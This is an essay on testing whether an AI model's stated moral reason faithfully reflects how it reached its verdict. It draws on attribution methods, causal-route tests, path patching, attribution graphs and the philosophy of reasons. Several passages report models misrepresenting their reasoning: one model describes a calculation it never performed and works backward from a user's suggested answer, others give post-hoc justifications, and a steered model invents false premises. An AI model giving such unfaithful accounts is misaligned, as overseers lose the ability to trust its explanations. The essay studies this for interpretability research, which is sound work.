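Two invented models illustrate the proof. Suppose the patient's insistence on secrecy can range from 0 to 10, and is 8 in this case. In model A, the contribution of insistence to silence rises steadily across the range and is 3 when insistence is 8. In model B, the contribution rises to 5 when insistence is 6, then falls, and is back down to 3 when insistence is 8. With a baseline of 0, a complete and linear method gives insistence an attribution of 3 in both models. Yet if the patient insisted slightly more, the contribution would rise in model A and fall in model B. The general proof constructs such pairs for any attribution and any two descriptions.

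This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on local slopes did much better on some of the tabular sets, but no method did well on the images.

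The theorem assumes features that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a confidence that is either present or absent, but the same problem can arise there. The Shapley shares of the verdict are the same whether the risk weighs 3 or 5, but removing confidentiality would change the verdict only when the risk weighs 5. A hospital therefore cannot use the shares to determine whether a waiver of confidentiality would change the model's advice.

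One reply is to add assumptions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be computing. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the developer can vouch that the model's slopes and curvature are small. A developer could also supply explanations for a neighbourhood of similar cases, which would have distinguished model A from model B.

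Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question the axioms instead. They argue that it is too restrictive to require completeness, or to require that a feature which never affects the output always get zero. They keep linearity and build attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it. This may produce better explanations for some purposes, but without completeness the attributions need not add up to the score, so the attribution to confidentiality may not be a share of any total.

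*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups can succeed. In the epilepsy case, group attribution would give confidentiality and damage to trust a joint share when the model doesn't treat them separately. That would be less specific than the stated reason, but it would avoid dividing the share arbitrarily.

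Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a definite question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can take many runs. In their example of checking whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a network, about 20,000 runs detect an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. A researcher who has located a few yes-or-no considerations needs far fewer. To calculate exact Shapley values for three considerations against a fixed risk, she has to run the model on all eight combinations anyway. She can see from those eight verdicts what happens when she removes or restores any of the considerations, so she should report the verdicts along with the shares.

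## Presence on the active pathway: was the reason used this time?

A stated reason meets the fourth criterion, presence on the active pathway, if the model's representation of it was active while the model processed this prompt and affected the verdict through the internal steps that produced it. A full table of the verdicts a model would give under every combination of considerations doesn't show how it reached this one. In the epilepsy case, two networks could agree on all eight combinations even if one adds up weights and the other looks up stored answers.

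Confidentiality passes this test in the original example because its 3 points went into the sum, the sum came out above 0, and the model answered "do not tell". The patient's refusal and the damage to trust also pass, and so does the risk to colleagues, which contributed −3 to the same sum. Being on the active pathway therefore doesn't show whether a consideration favoured silence or telling. A researcher checking "because of confidentiality" should also require that confidentiality favoured silence.

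### Decodable, active and used

Confidentiality is decodable if a probe can use the model's activations to tell cases involving medical information shared in confidence from cases that don't. Decodability is assessed across many prompts, and the probe may succeed by combining traces of hospitals, secrets and embarrassment that no later layer combines. Confidentiality is active in a particular run if the part of the network that represents it has its usual value for cases involving a confidence. It is used if that value affected the steps that led to the verdict.

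A representation of confidentiality can be active without affecting the verdict. The model might reach the verdict by other means and use the representation only to write the sentence about confidentiality, or to answer a later question about who knows of the epilepsy. A researcher can show that the representation was active by comparing its reading in this run with its reading in a matching case where nobody confided anything. To show that the model used it to reach the verdict, she has to intervene on the representation and trace the effect.

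### A case the model recognises

In the version of the epilepsy case where the patient has expressed no wish either way, the score is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, and without confidentiality it would be −1. But the model might have learned a shortcut if its training included this case many times as an exam question with the answer "do not tell". When the words "epilepsy", "doctor" and "employer" appear together, a recognition unit would then write "do not tell" directly and shut off the weighing of considerations.

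The model still represents confidentiality, and would answer correctly if asked whether the patient spoke in confidence. If the model had done the weighing, confidentiality would have been enough for it to favour silence. But it didn't, so "because of confidentiality" is a false report of how the model reached this verdict.

This is a case of preemption, which *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) illustrates with a trainee assassin on his first mission. The trainee shoots and the victim dies, but his supervisor would have shot the victim if the trainee had lost his nerve. The trainee killed the victim, even though the death didn't depend on his shot. In the exam case, recognition corresponds to the trainee's shot and the weighing to the supervisor's.

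The four criteria disagree about confidentiality here:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove confidentiality | The verdict stays "do not tell" |
| Switch off recognition, then restore confidentiality | The verdict changes from "tell" to "do not tell" |
| Divide the verdict between confidentiality and recognition by Shapley values | Each gets 1/2 |
| Follow confidentiality's effect in the actual run | It stops before the verdict |

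The Shapley result is the most misleading. With the damage to trust and the risk in the background, either recognition or confidentiality is enough for silence, so whichever is added first gets the credit. Averaging over both orders gives confidentiality half the credit for a verdict to which it contributed nothing, because the method counts the effect confidentiality would have if recognition were absent.

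A small change to the shortcut would reverse the result. If the recognition unit responded to the fact that the patient had confided something, and not merely to the three words, confidentiality would be on the active pathway. The stated reason would then be true, but confidentiality would be there through habit, so any suggestion that the model had balanced it against the danger would still be false.

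### Testing a route

Hitchcock turns the intuition about the assassins into a test. He represents a situation as variables joined by equations. A route is a chain of variables in which each one appears in the equation for the next. To test a route from X to Z, a researcher holds every variable between X and Z that is not on the route at its actual value, then changes X. The route is active if Z changes.

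For the exam case, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations are:

weighing = 1 if confidentiality = 1 and recognition = 0, otherwise 0

silence = 1 if recognition = 1 or weighing = 1, otherwise 0

In the actual run, recognition and confidentiality are both 1, the weighing is 0 and silence is 1. To test recognition's direct route, the researcher holds the weighing at 0 and sets recognition to 0. Silence falls to 0, so the route is active. Confidentiality's only route runs through the weighing. If she sets confidentiality to 0, the weighing stays at 0 and silence stays at 1, so the route is inactive.

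In a real network, she can do something similar with path patching. She changes what one part sends along a chosen route and keeps every other part's inputs as they were in the original run. This prevents backup heads from responding to the change, as the test requires.

The test can miss an active route when several causes operate together. In the original epilepsy case, removing confidentiality lowers the score from 4 to 1 but does not change the verdict, so the test detects an active route from confidentiality to the score but none to the verdict. Hitchcock concedes that his test detects no active route in cases of symmetric overdetermination, and cites Halpern and Pearl for a remedy. For an additive model, it is simpler to test the route to the score and then check that the score determined the verdict.

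### Production and dependence

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* offers one answer to why the route matters, even if a hospital mostly wants to know what the model will do next. It argues that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. A later event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without it, and the earlier event produces the later one if it helps to bring it about. The trainee's shot produced the death, though the death didn't depend on it.

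According to Hall, production has a property that dependence lacks, which he calls intrinsicness. Only the process connecting two events and the laws of nature determine whether one produced the other, so unused backups nearby make no difference. In another version of the bottle example, Suzy's rock arrives just before Billy's. Her throw breaks the bottle in the same way whether or not Billy is there, but the breakage depends on her throw only if he is absent. A stated reason seems to be a claim about production in this respect. If engineers added a backup to a model, its earlier reports of why it advised silence would not become false.

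Hall's examples also show the reverse, dependence without production. Suzy is now a bomber pilot and Billy is her escort. Billy, hundreds of miles from her, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process runs from his shot to the bombing.

A moral reason could work like Billy, by blocking something else. Imagine that silence is a model's default answer to questions about doctors, that an alarm about danger at work would override the default, and that confidentiality switches the alarm off. Without confidentiality, the alarm would sound and the model would answer "tell". Strictly speaking, confidentiality doesn't produce the silence, but a doctor who says "I kept quiet because it was confidential" may mean precisely that confidentiality ruled out acting on her alarm. It would be unreasonable to call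 her report unfaithful, so the criterion should count reasons that work this way. Hitchcock's test counts this one, because setting confidentiality to 0 changes the verdict along the route through the alarm.

Philosophers have not settled how the two relations fit together. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is one kind of causal reality, which we talk about at two levels. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none fully analyzes causation in other terms, though some help distinguish useful notions such as total, contributing and actual causes. Those notions are enough for a test of faithfulness, as long as the researcher says which one she tested.

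### A signal present before and after training, but used only after

Real models can contain decodable information that they don't use. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous preprint submitted to an interpretability workshop, compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

The test set contains 100 moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each comes in three versions of 400 to 900 characters: one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract. After each version, the models had to say whether the actions were justified. The score is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and the shift is the score for the sympathetic version minus the score for the condemning one.

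| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe for framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment of framing with the answer, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probes distinguished sympathetic from condemning versions of dilemmas not used to train them almost equally well in both models, but the framing shifted the answer in only one. The last row of the table gives the cosine between two directions: the average difference between the two framings, and the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output. These directions were nearly at right angles in every layer of the pretrained model, but the angle between them narrowed at around layer 25 of 34 in the tuned model.

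The individual shifts were probably small, rather than large shifts in opposite directions that averaged to zero. The 95% confidence interval for the pretrained model runs from −0.09 to +0.16, and an interval that narrow over 100 dilemmas implies that most individual shifts were smaller than 1 logit.

Interventions on the tuned model support the claim that it used the framing. At layer 20, the study copied the activations for the last word from one version of a dilemma into the run for another. Copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one moved the score 89% of the way to the condemning score. The reverse patch moved it only 52% of the way to the sympathetic score. These figures come from the 83 dilemmas where the two scores differed enough to make the fractions stable. The tuned model leaned towards condemnation even on the abstract versions, with an average score of −8.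 The preprint attributes the difference between the patches to this lean, since the first patch pushed with it and the second against it.

Copying a whole list of activations transfers everything the model has computed about the case so far, not only the framing. A narrower test removed a four-dimensional subspace built from the differences between framings. Removing it at layer 20 shrank the shift by 82%, even when any overlap with the "Yes" minus "No" direction was first taken out of the subspace. Removing random subspaces of the same size shrank the shift by at most 23%.

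Part of the pathway runs through particular attention heads. Replacing the output of ten heads with its average over the dataset reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, a drop of 59%. Replacing ten random heads left it at about 12.4. Ten other heads opposed the shift, which rose to 14.65 without them. The study did not locate the parts that carried the remaining 41% of the effect.

The preprint concludes that training changed how the model reads out the framing, not whether the model represents it. The numbers fit that conclusion, but describing the framing as "unused" in the pretrained model needs some care, because a model that only continues text may not treat a question as a request for a judgement. In that case, there was no verdict for the framing to influence. The study also reports patching and ablation only for the tuned model, so the evidence on the pretrained model is limited to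 the small shift and the lack of alignment.

The label "framing" is also uncertain. In one sympathetic version, the man who sends giants to flatten the world explains that every nation had agreed to exterminate his people. In the condemning version, a refugee boy describes the giants crushing his family. The two narrators mention different facts, some of which bear on whether the act was justified. In a control on ten dilemmas that kept style, length and emotional vocabulary the same, the shift was still 10.78, so tone alone doesn't explain the result. But part of what the tuned model used may have been moral considerations rather than slant.

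The experiment measures only the preference for "Yes" or "No", so it doesn't test stated reasons. All ten tuned models in the wider comparison (2 to 32 billion parameters) shifted in the same direction, but the comparison with a pretrained version covers only one small model. Even so, the experiment gives clear reason to be cautious about probes, because a probe for confidentiality might score above 0.9 both in a model that uses confidentiality to decide and in one that ignores it.

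### Drawing the route for one prompt

Patching tests a route that the researcher already suspects. Attribution graphs, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025, are a way to look for routes without naming them first. The method produces a diagram for a single prompt, in which the points are features and the arrows show how much each one contributed to the next. The researchers build it roughly as follows:

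1. They train a substitute for the parts of each layer outside the attention heads. It does the same calculation with a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Where the substitute's result differs from the model's, they add a correction, so that the two end with the same output.
3. They fix the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head draws on each earlier word, at the values from this run. They also fix the step that rescales activations. The input to every feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections.
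4. They calculate the strength of each arrow: contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one.
5. Working back from the answer, they keep the strongest arrows and group features that seem to mean the same thing.
6. They suppress or boost some of these features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

If a confidentiality feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "keep quiet" feature has a strength of 0.5, the arrow between them has a weight of 1.5. In the exam case, a good graph would show a thick arrow from recognition to "do not tell". Confidentiality might appear in the full graph, but no chain of arrows would lead from it to the answer.

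The graph leaves out a good deal. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it shows what a head carried forward but not why the head attended there. If confidentiality affected the verdict by directing attention to the word "refuses", the graph would omit that influence. The corrections stand for computation that nobody has explained. The graph also omits inactive features, so in the exam case it would not show that recognition had shut off the weighing, and in the model with the alarm it would not show that confidentiality had silenced the alarm. The substitute may also reach the same output as the model by different steps, so the last stage of testing is essential.

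In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used these graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal steps on math problems. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model calculating the root as it claimed. Another required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not compute. It wrote down a value anyway, and the graph showed no sign of the calculation it described.

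In a third run, the user added that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last steps of the problem were to multiply the cosine by 5 and round down. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's 4 to a cosine of 0.8, which would give that answer. The model then presented the 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

In a moral version of the third run, a user might say he is sure that the doctor must keep quiet, and the model would work backward to considerations that support this. Confidentiality would be active and would shape the text, but it would come after the conclusion. A few worked examples can't show how often this happens, with moral questions or with sums, but they do show that reasoning written in the same confident tone can have any of the three origins.

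### Written reasoning as cause or justification

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can be part of the pathway because the model takes its earlier words as input when it continues. If the text says "the patient spoke in confidence, so the doctor should keep quiet", those words may cause the verdict, or they may justify a verdict that the activations already made likely.

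Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tested this on sums, where it is clear what each step should depend on. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 256 additions of three-digit numbers with written steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". Then they changed a number in the steps. If the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on the text should give 641 instead of 541.

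It did so in only 21% of cases for that step, and in 39% on average across the five steps they tested. In most of the other cases, it wrote the number that would have been correct without the alteration. When they altered the total at the end of the last addition, the model repeated the altered total in its next sentence ("So the sum is ...") about half the time and gave the original total otherwise.

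They also let the model continue freely after an alteration, and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 44 the model openly corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong total. In the other 14 it reached the right total without first admitting an error, sometimes by adding an unnecessary step, such as adding 500 and subtracting 325. Those 14 look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The 44 open corrections are harder to classify, because the model could have corrected the step either after checking it or because it conflicted with a total already computed.

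The rest of the study suggests that the written steps do matter. When Kang and colleagues changed both mentions of 511, so that the text agreed with itself, the model followed the altered number every time. They then changed only one mention again, but forced the model to use attention patterns from unaltered sums. It followed the altered number in 73% of cases, up from 21%. With attention patterns from other altered sums, the figure was 15%. So the alteration seems to have changed the model's attention patterns and made it rely less on the altered text.

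The supervisor in Hitchcock's example behaves like this. The model relies on the text while it is consistent, and draws on another source of the answer when the text contains a contradiction. The other source isn't wholly inactive in the meantime, since both answers often had some probability in the same run. But a researcher who changes one word of a model's reasoning and sees the same answer can't infer that the model didn't use the reasoning in the original run, because the change itself may have made the answer independent of the reasoning.

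If she changes "spoke in confidence" to "spoke at a public meeting" in the model's text but leaves the prompt alone, the two will conflict, and the model may go back to the prompt. She should also try changing every mention consistently, or patching the middle layers, where Kang and colleagues found that interventions on the sums had the most effect. However, the model can find the right answer to a sum without writing anything, and it may rely more on its written steps for a hard dilemma.

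Evidence from less mathematical questions suggests that a model can form its answer early. In an experiment on Gemma 2 9B, researchers trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations at the last word before it began reasoning. One of the four tasks was to say whether a piece of social behaviour was acceptable. On that task and two others, the probes predicted the answer well, scoring a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time.

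The researchers then steered the model away from its original answer while it reasoned. Of 69 responses to questions about sport under strong steering, 34 stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In another 31, the model invented false premises that supported its conclusion, such as that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball. Steering had evidently shaped the reasons as well as the answer. This shows what an early leaning towards an answer can do, but the leaning may be weaker in a run without steering. Steering may also have disturbed the model's information about sport.

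A stated reason can be faithful even when the verdict came before the written reasoning. A doctor may see at once that she must keep quiet because she was told something in confidence, and explain this a minute later. Her explanation is accurate even though it didn't cause her decision. Similarly, confidentiality may have produced the model's early leaning before it wrote any reasoning. An experiment on the text alone would correctly classify the model's explanation as a justification, but would not show whether it is also true. To find out, a researcher has to trace the route from confidentiality to the early leaning.

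### Links that don't add up to a chain

Tracing a route usually means establishing it link by link, and Mueller argues that this can go wrong. Dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In his example, which Hitchcock credits to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking, but it would be absurd to say that he survived because of the boulder.

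A moral verdict can have the same structure. Suppose the considerations for silence add 2 to the score and the risk to colleagues subtracts 3. The risk also leads the model to generate safer alternatives, such as moving the patient to a desk job, and these add 3.

score = 2 − 3 + 3 = 2

Without the alternatives, the score would fall from 2 to −1 and the model would answer "tell", so the verdict depends on them. The model generates alternatives only because of the risk. But removing the risk would remove both its own −3 and the alternatives' +3, so the score would still be 2. A diagram would show an unbroken chain from the risk to silence, and a careless reader might conclude that the model kept quiet because colleagues were in danger.

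Mueller thinks that such failures will be common in networks. He cites Halpern's result that a chain holds if every route from the first step to the last passes through the middle step, and the first step can give the middle step any of its possible values. Units in a network rarely meet these conditions. With 1,000 units in each layer, there are 1,000 routes between two units separated by one layer, and a billion between two units separated by three.

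Hitchcock's test is meant to handle the boulder case because it examines the whole route rather than each link. It also handles the risk to colleagues, as long as the model of the case has only three variables (risk, alternatives and verdict). Setting the risk to 0 removes both of its effects and leaves the verdict the same, so the route through the alternatives is inactive. But a network has units between these variables. If the model also includes a variable for "danger", which carries the −3 from the risk to the score, the test requires the researcher to hold danger at its actual value while she sets the risk to 0. The alternatives vanish, the −3 stays, and the score falls to −1. The route through the alternatives is now active, although only the model's level of detail has changed.

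This is a serious difficulty for a criterion applied to networks, because researchers can always look at finer parts. Hitchcock says that a suitable model should leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously, but a danger signal without any risk is not obviously remote. *How to Trace a Causal Process* (Gallow, 2023) offers a theory whose claims about causes never have to be withdrawn when someone adds variables. Under that theory, added detail would not overturn a positive finding, though it might still produce a new one.

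A more modest solution for a stated reason is to report both the effect along the route and the net effect over all routes. In a later paper, Hitchcock allows that our causal judgements sometimes concern one route and sometimes the total. The risk to colleagues has a real effect through the alternatives but a net effect of zero. "Because there were safer alternatives" would be an accurate statement of the reason, but "because of the risk" would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the danger favoured silence.

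Mueller advises reading every arrow in a diagram as a local claim about two neighbouring parts, and testing separately whether the first part affects the output. He doesn't want researchers to discard parts that fail this test, because they may explain how an important representation arose. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small model, found a feature that helps it continue numbered lists, but the study's diagram had no arrows leading into that feature. Mueller traced the feature back and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing ones. Similarly, a unit that responds to "told only his doctor" might have no detectable effect on the verdict by itself and still be part of how the model came to represent that something was told in confidence.

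### How strong must the route be?

The criterion may, on the other hand, let in too much. In a dense network, each active unit feeds a large part of the next layer, so almost anything the model represents will change the score a little. If the employer's dislike of paperwork adds 0.001 to a score of 4, it has an active route to the score. Hall accepts the corresponding result for causation in general. In the broad sense of "cause" he analyses, oxygen is among the causes of a forest fire, and the Big Bang may be among the causes of today's snowfall. But people who give a reason mean something narrower than a cause in this sense.

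The criterion needs a threshold. Hitchcock offers an optional one, under which a route counts as active only if changing its start makes a "substantial" difference to its end. He admits that this is less precise but thinks it fits ordinary judgement better. Mueller objects that the cut-offs interpretability researchers already use are arbitrary.

A researcher should add up the effects of all the routes before she applies a threshold. Confidentiality might add 3 to the score through 100 separate routes, each worth 0.03. A program that discards every route worth less than 0.1 would remove all of them, and confidentiality would appear to have played no part. She can set a lower limit for the threshold by running the same intervention on random parts of the network, as *Decoded but Unused* does with random heads. Replacing ten random heads changed the shift by 0.23 logits on average, with a standard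 deviation of 0.95, so an effect of half a logit in that experiment would mean very little. She would still need to decide how large a detectable effect must be to count as a reason.

The exam case shows that this criterion, even with a threshold, differs from attribution share. A Shapley calculation gives confidentiality half the credit there because of what it would have done, but the effect that reached the verdict is zero, so confidentiality fails any threshold above zero. In real networks the effect will seldom be exactly zero. If recognition damped the weighing by 95%, confidentiality would still add 0.15 to the score. The explanation "because of confidentiality" would then be slightly true, but it would mislead a person who relied on it almost as badly as if the effect were zero.

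## When a verdict rests on many weak considerations

Any threshold for how much a reason must contribute causes trouble when a verdict has no strong reasons behind it. Suppose a shop manager asks a model whether he may give Ana, his newest employee, every weekend shift for a year. The model answers "do not do it". Twenty considerations, each with a weight of 1, push it toward that answer. For example, nobody asked Ana, the staff had agreed to take turns, and she would miss her choir. One consideration pushes the other way with a weight of 10, which is that the arrangement would save a struggling shop money.

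score = (20 × 1) − 10 = 10

As before, the verdict holds if and only if the score is above 0. The reason stated in the answer is that nobody asked Ana, which is one of the twenty considerations.

| Criterion | Calculation | Result for "nobody asked Ana" |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 10 − 1 = 9 | The verdict stays the same without it |
| Sufficiency | 1 − 10 = −9 | It is not enough to outweigh the savings |
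| Attribution share | 1/20 | It supplies 5% of the support |
| Active pathway | +1 reaches the score | It passes |

The other nineteen get the same results. Each single reason the model could have given therefore fails the tests of necessity and sufficiency but passes the test of presence on the active pathway. The 5% share is accurate, but choosing a threshold for it is hard. A threshold above 5% would leave this verdict with no faithful reason, and a threshold below it would admit very minor reasons in other cases. Effects this small are also hard to measure. The score is a plain sum (an ADDER gate), so removing or restoring one consideration should shift it by exactly 1, but removing random parts of a real network might shift it just as much.

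Under Halpern's definition of an actual cause, all three considerations against telling had a role in the epilepsy case, and all twenty have one here. The drawback is the number of causes. Removing any ten of the twenty brings the score to 0, so each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten is a cause. "Any ten of these twenty" summarizes them compactly, but only because the weights are equal.

A manager who reads "because nobody asked Ana" may go and ask her. If she agrees, he will wrongly expect the verdict to change.

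### How many other things would have to change

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a graded measure that builds on an early version of Halpern's definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the consideration decisive. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. The measure doesn't account for intentions or alternatives, so "responsibility" does not mean moral responsibility. The standard example is an election.

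| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for the winner, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| One vote for the winner, 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| One of the twenty considerations about Ana | 9 | 1/10 |
| Confidentiality in the epilepsy case | 1 | 1/2 |

After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one voter's switch could reverse the result. At 6–5, each voter on the winning side is decisive. In Ana's case, removing "nobody asked Ana" would change the verdict only after nine other considerations had been removed, leaving 11 against 10. In the epilepsy case, the score is 4. Removing the patient's refusal lowers it to 2, which makes confidentiality, with its weight of 3, decisive.

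Like Halpern's definition, the measure excludes idle reasons, so Ana's shoe size would get 0. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to work out how many faults a system can tolerate. In Ana's case, 1/10 means that the verdict would survive the loss of any nine considerations, so the manager would have to deal with ten to change it.

The degree of responsibility is a poor guide to weight, however. Confidentiality, the refusal and the damage to trust all get 1/2, although confidentiality weighs more than the other two. The degrees also can't be read as shares, since they add up to 2 for Ana's twenty considerations and to 11/6 for the unanimous election. Halpern's later restatement, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), warns that they do not behave like probabilities.

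The result also depends on which changes a researcher allows. The considerations about Ana can only be removed here, whereas votes can switch sides. If the considerations could switch sides too (perhaps Ana turns out to want the weekends), each change would move the score by 2, k would fall to 4, and the degree would be 1/5. If the savings could grow until they weighed 19, that change alone would make every consideration decisive, and the degree would be 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same sensitivity in an example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives just before Billy's. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if they allow a comparison in which Billy's accurate throw somehow misses, and 1/2 if they don't.

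Researchers already use the measure as an attribution score for programs that sort inputs into classes. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example with four yes-or-no inputs. Changing the first input alone changes the output, so its score is 1. Changing the second input changes the output only if two others change as well, so its score is 1/3. Finding the smallest number of changes is easy in Ana's case only because the weights are known and equal. In general it is intractable, even with yes-or-no inputs.

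### Whether reasons add up

All this arithmetic assumes that the weights of reasons add, but philosophers disagree about whether they do. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* begins with a case that fits the assumption. A cinema and a restaurant lie across a bridge with a $25 toll. If the film is a reason of strength 20 to cross and the meal is a reason of strength 15, neither is worth the toll by itself, but both together are.

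The next case, which Nair adapts from John Horty, does not fit. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. But rain makes heat more bearable, so the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone. Suppose the pleasure of running has a weight of 2.5.

| Weather | Weight against running | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cool and dry | 0 | run |
| Hot and dry | 3 | do not run |
| Cool and wet | 3 | do not run |
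| Hot and wet | 2 | run |

Heat adds 3 to the case against running on a dry day but subtracts 1 on a wet day, when it lowers the total from 3 to 2. For a hot, wet day, the Shapley value averages these effects and gives heat a weight of 1, which isn't its effect in either kind of weather. A researcher who ablated a model's representation of heat would correctly measure 3 or −1, depending on whether the prompt described a dry or a wet day, so heat has no single weight.

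*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticises a way of testing whether a factor matters morally. A philosopher compares two cases that differ only in that factor. If she judges them differently, the factor matters, and if she doesn't, she concludes that it is irrelevant everywhere. That conclusion is safe only if the factor contributes the same amount whatever else is present. An ablation experiment makes the same kind of comparison in a network. It is sound for the prompt the researcher used, but she would repeat the fallacy if she assumed that the measured weight held for the next prompt.

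Considerations can also count for more together than the sum of what they count for separately. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone. Similarly, the fact that Ana has a small child and the lack of weekend childcare might each count for little alone but for a great deal together.

Jonathan Dancy's holism is more radical. Donnan (2008), in *Philosophical Society's Members' Day 2008*, summarises the view that Dancy rejects, atomism, as the claim that a feature which is a reason in one case must be a reason in every other case and must always push the same way. Dancy's counterexample is a promise. That a man promised to do something is normally a reason for him to do it, but it may be no reason at all if someone extracted the promise under duress. Dancy doesn't treat the absence of duress as a second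 reason to keep the promise. He calls it an enabler, a condition that allows the promise to count. In numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

contribution = 4 × promised × free from duress

When a promise is made freely, the contribution is 4, and removing either the promise or its freedom reduces it to 0. The two factors are equally necessary, and each is sufficient when the other is present. Each has a Shapley value of 2, and both are on the active pathway. So if Dancy is right that only the promise is a reason, none of the four criteria distinguishes the promise from its enabler. The answer "because he promised" would get only half the credit, even though it names the only reason.

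An atomist can reply that the reason was a *free* promise all along, and that a free promise always counts in favour of keeping it. This puts the interaction inside the description of the reason. A researcher could look for a single feature in a network that represents free promises, but finding one would show only how that network divides up the case, and wouldn't settle the dispute between atomists and holists.

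Philosophers called moral particularists draw a stronger conclusion from holism. According to *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007), they deny that anyone can state in finite terms how the reasons in a case combine. That claim is false of a network, because its parameters are a finite rule for combining whatever it represents. But the rule may have billions of terms, far too many for a one-line explanation.

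Nair tries to defend the principle that the weights of reasons add by restricting it to non-derivative reasons, which don't get their force from another reason. Heat and rain count against running only because of something else, such as discomfort, so the principle doesn't require their weights to add. The restriction also explains a variant of the bridge case in which the only showing of the film clashes with the only sitting at the restaurant. The film and the meal are still both reasons to cross, but they are no stronger together than separately, because they are reasons to take the means to two incompatible ends. Nair admits that the restriction excludes too much. Crossing the bridge is only a means to the film and the meal in the original case too, so the restricted principle can't explain why those reasons do add up.

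Adding up a long list of considerations can mean counting the same thing twice. *"Adding Up" Reasons* (Nair 2021) retells a case of Itai Sher's in which a treatment would prolong a patient's life by at least one year, and would also prolong it by at least two. Both facts favour the treatment, but adding their weights counts the first year twice. Ana's twenty considerations could overlap in the same way, if one is that she would lose her Saturdays and another is that she would lose her weekends. If the model counted her Saturdays twice, a faithful explanation would have to include both entries, which would expose the flaw in the judgement.

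### What a short answer could say

Few people want to read twenty reasons, so a model could group many of them under one heading. Suppose twelve of the considerations about Ana concern fairness, and the model outputs "it would be unfair". Removing all twelve gives a score of 8 − 10 = −2, so the group is necessary. Weighing only those twelve against the savings gives 12 − 10 = 2, so the group is also sufficient. It supplies 60% of the support and lies on the active pathway. The heading passes every test, although no single consideration under it is necessary or sufficient.

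But the group passes mainly because it is large. Any eleven of the twenty considerations would be both necessary and sufficient, including the first eleven in alphabetical order, so the result doesn't show that the model treated the matter as a question of fairness. A heading as broad as "it would be wrong" covers all twenty and explains nothing. A vague heading can also hide a disreputable consideration. "It would cause bad feeling" might cover both the staff's agreement to take turns and some weekend customers' dislike of Ana's accent.

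The researcher can guard against this by checking whether the network itself groups the facts. If the twelve facts feed a common representation of unfairness that influences the verdict, she can ablate that representation and leave the facts in place. A fall of about 12 in the score would show that the heading corresponds to a step in the calculation. If the facts affect the score separately, the heading is just a convenient description. Nair's distinction suggests first trying headings that name the source of the facts' force. For example, "it would be uncomfortable" is a better reason for not running than "it is hot", because discomfort counts against running in any weather.

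An answer could also avoid naming any particular reason. Watkins (2025), in *"Reason" En Masse*, examines the difference between saying there is "a reason" to do something and saying there is "plenty of reason" to do it. In Ana's case, "There is plenty of reason not to" would be true, but it would be equally true if all twenty considerations were prejudices.

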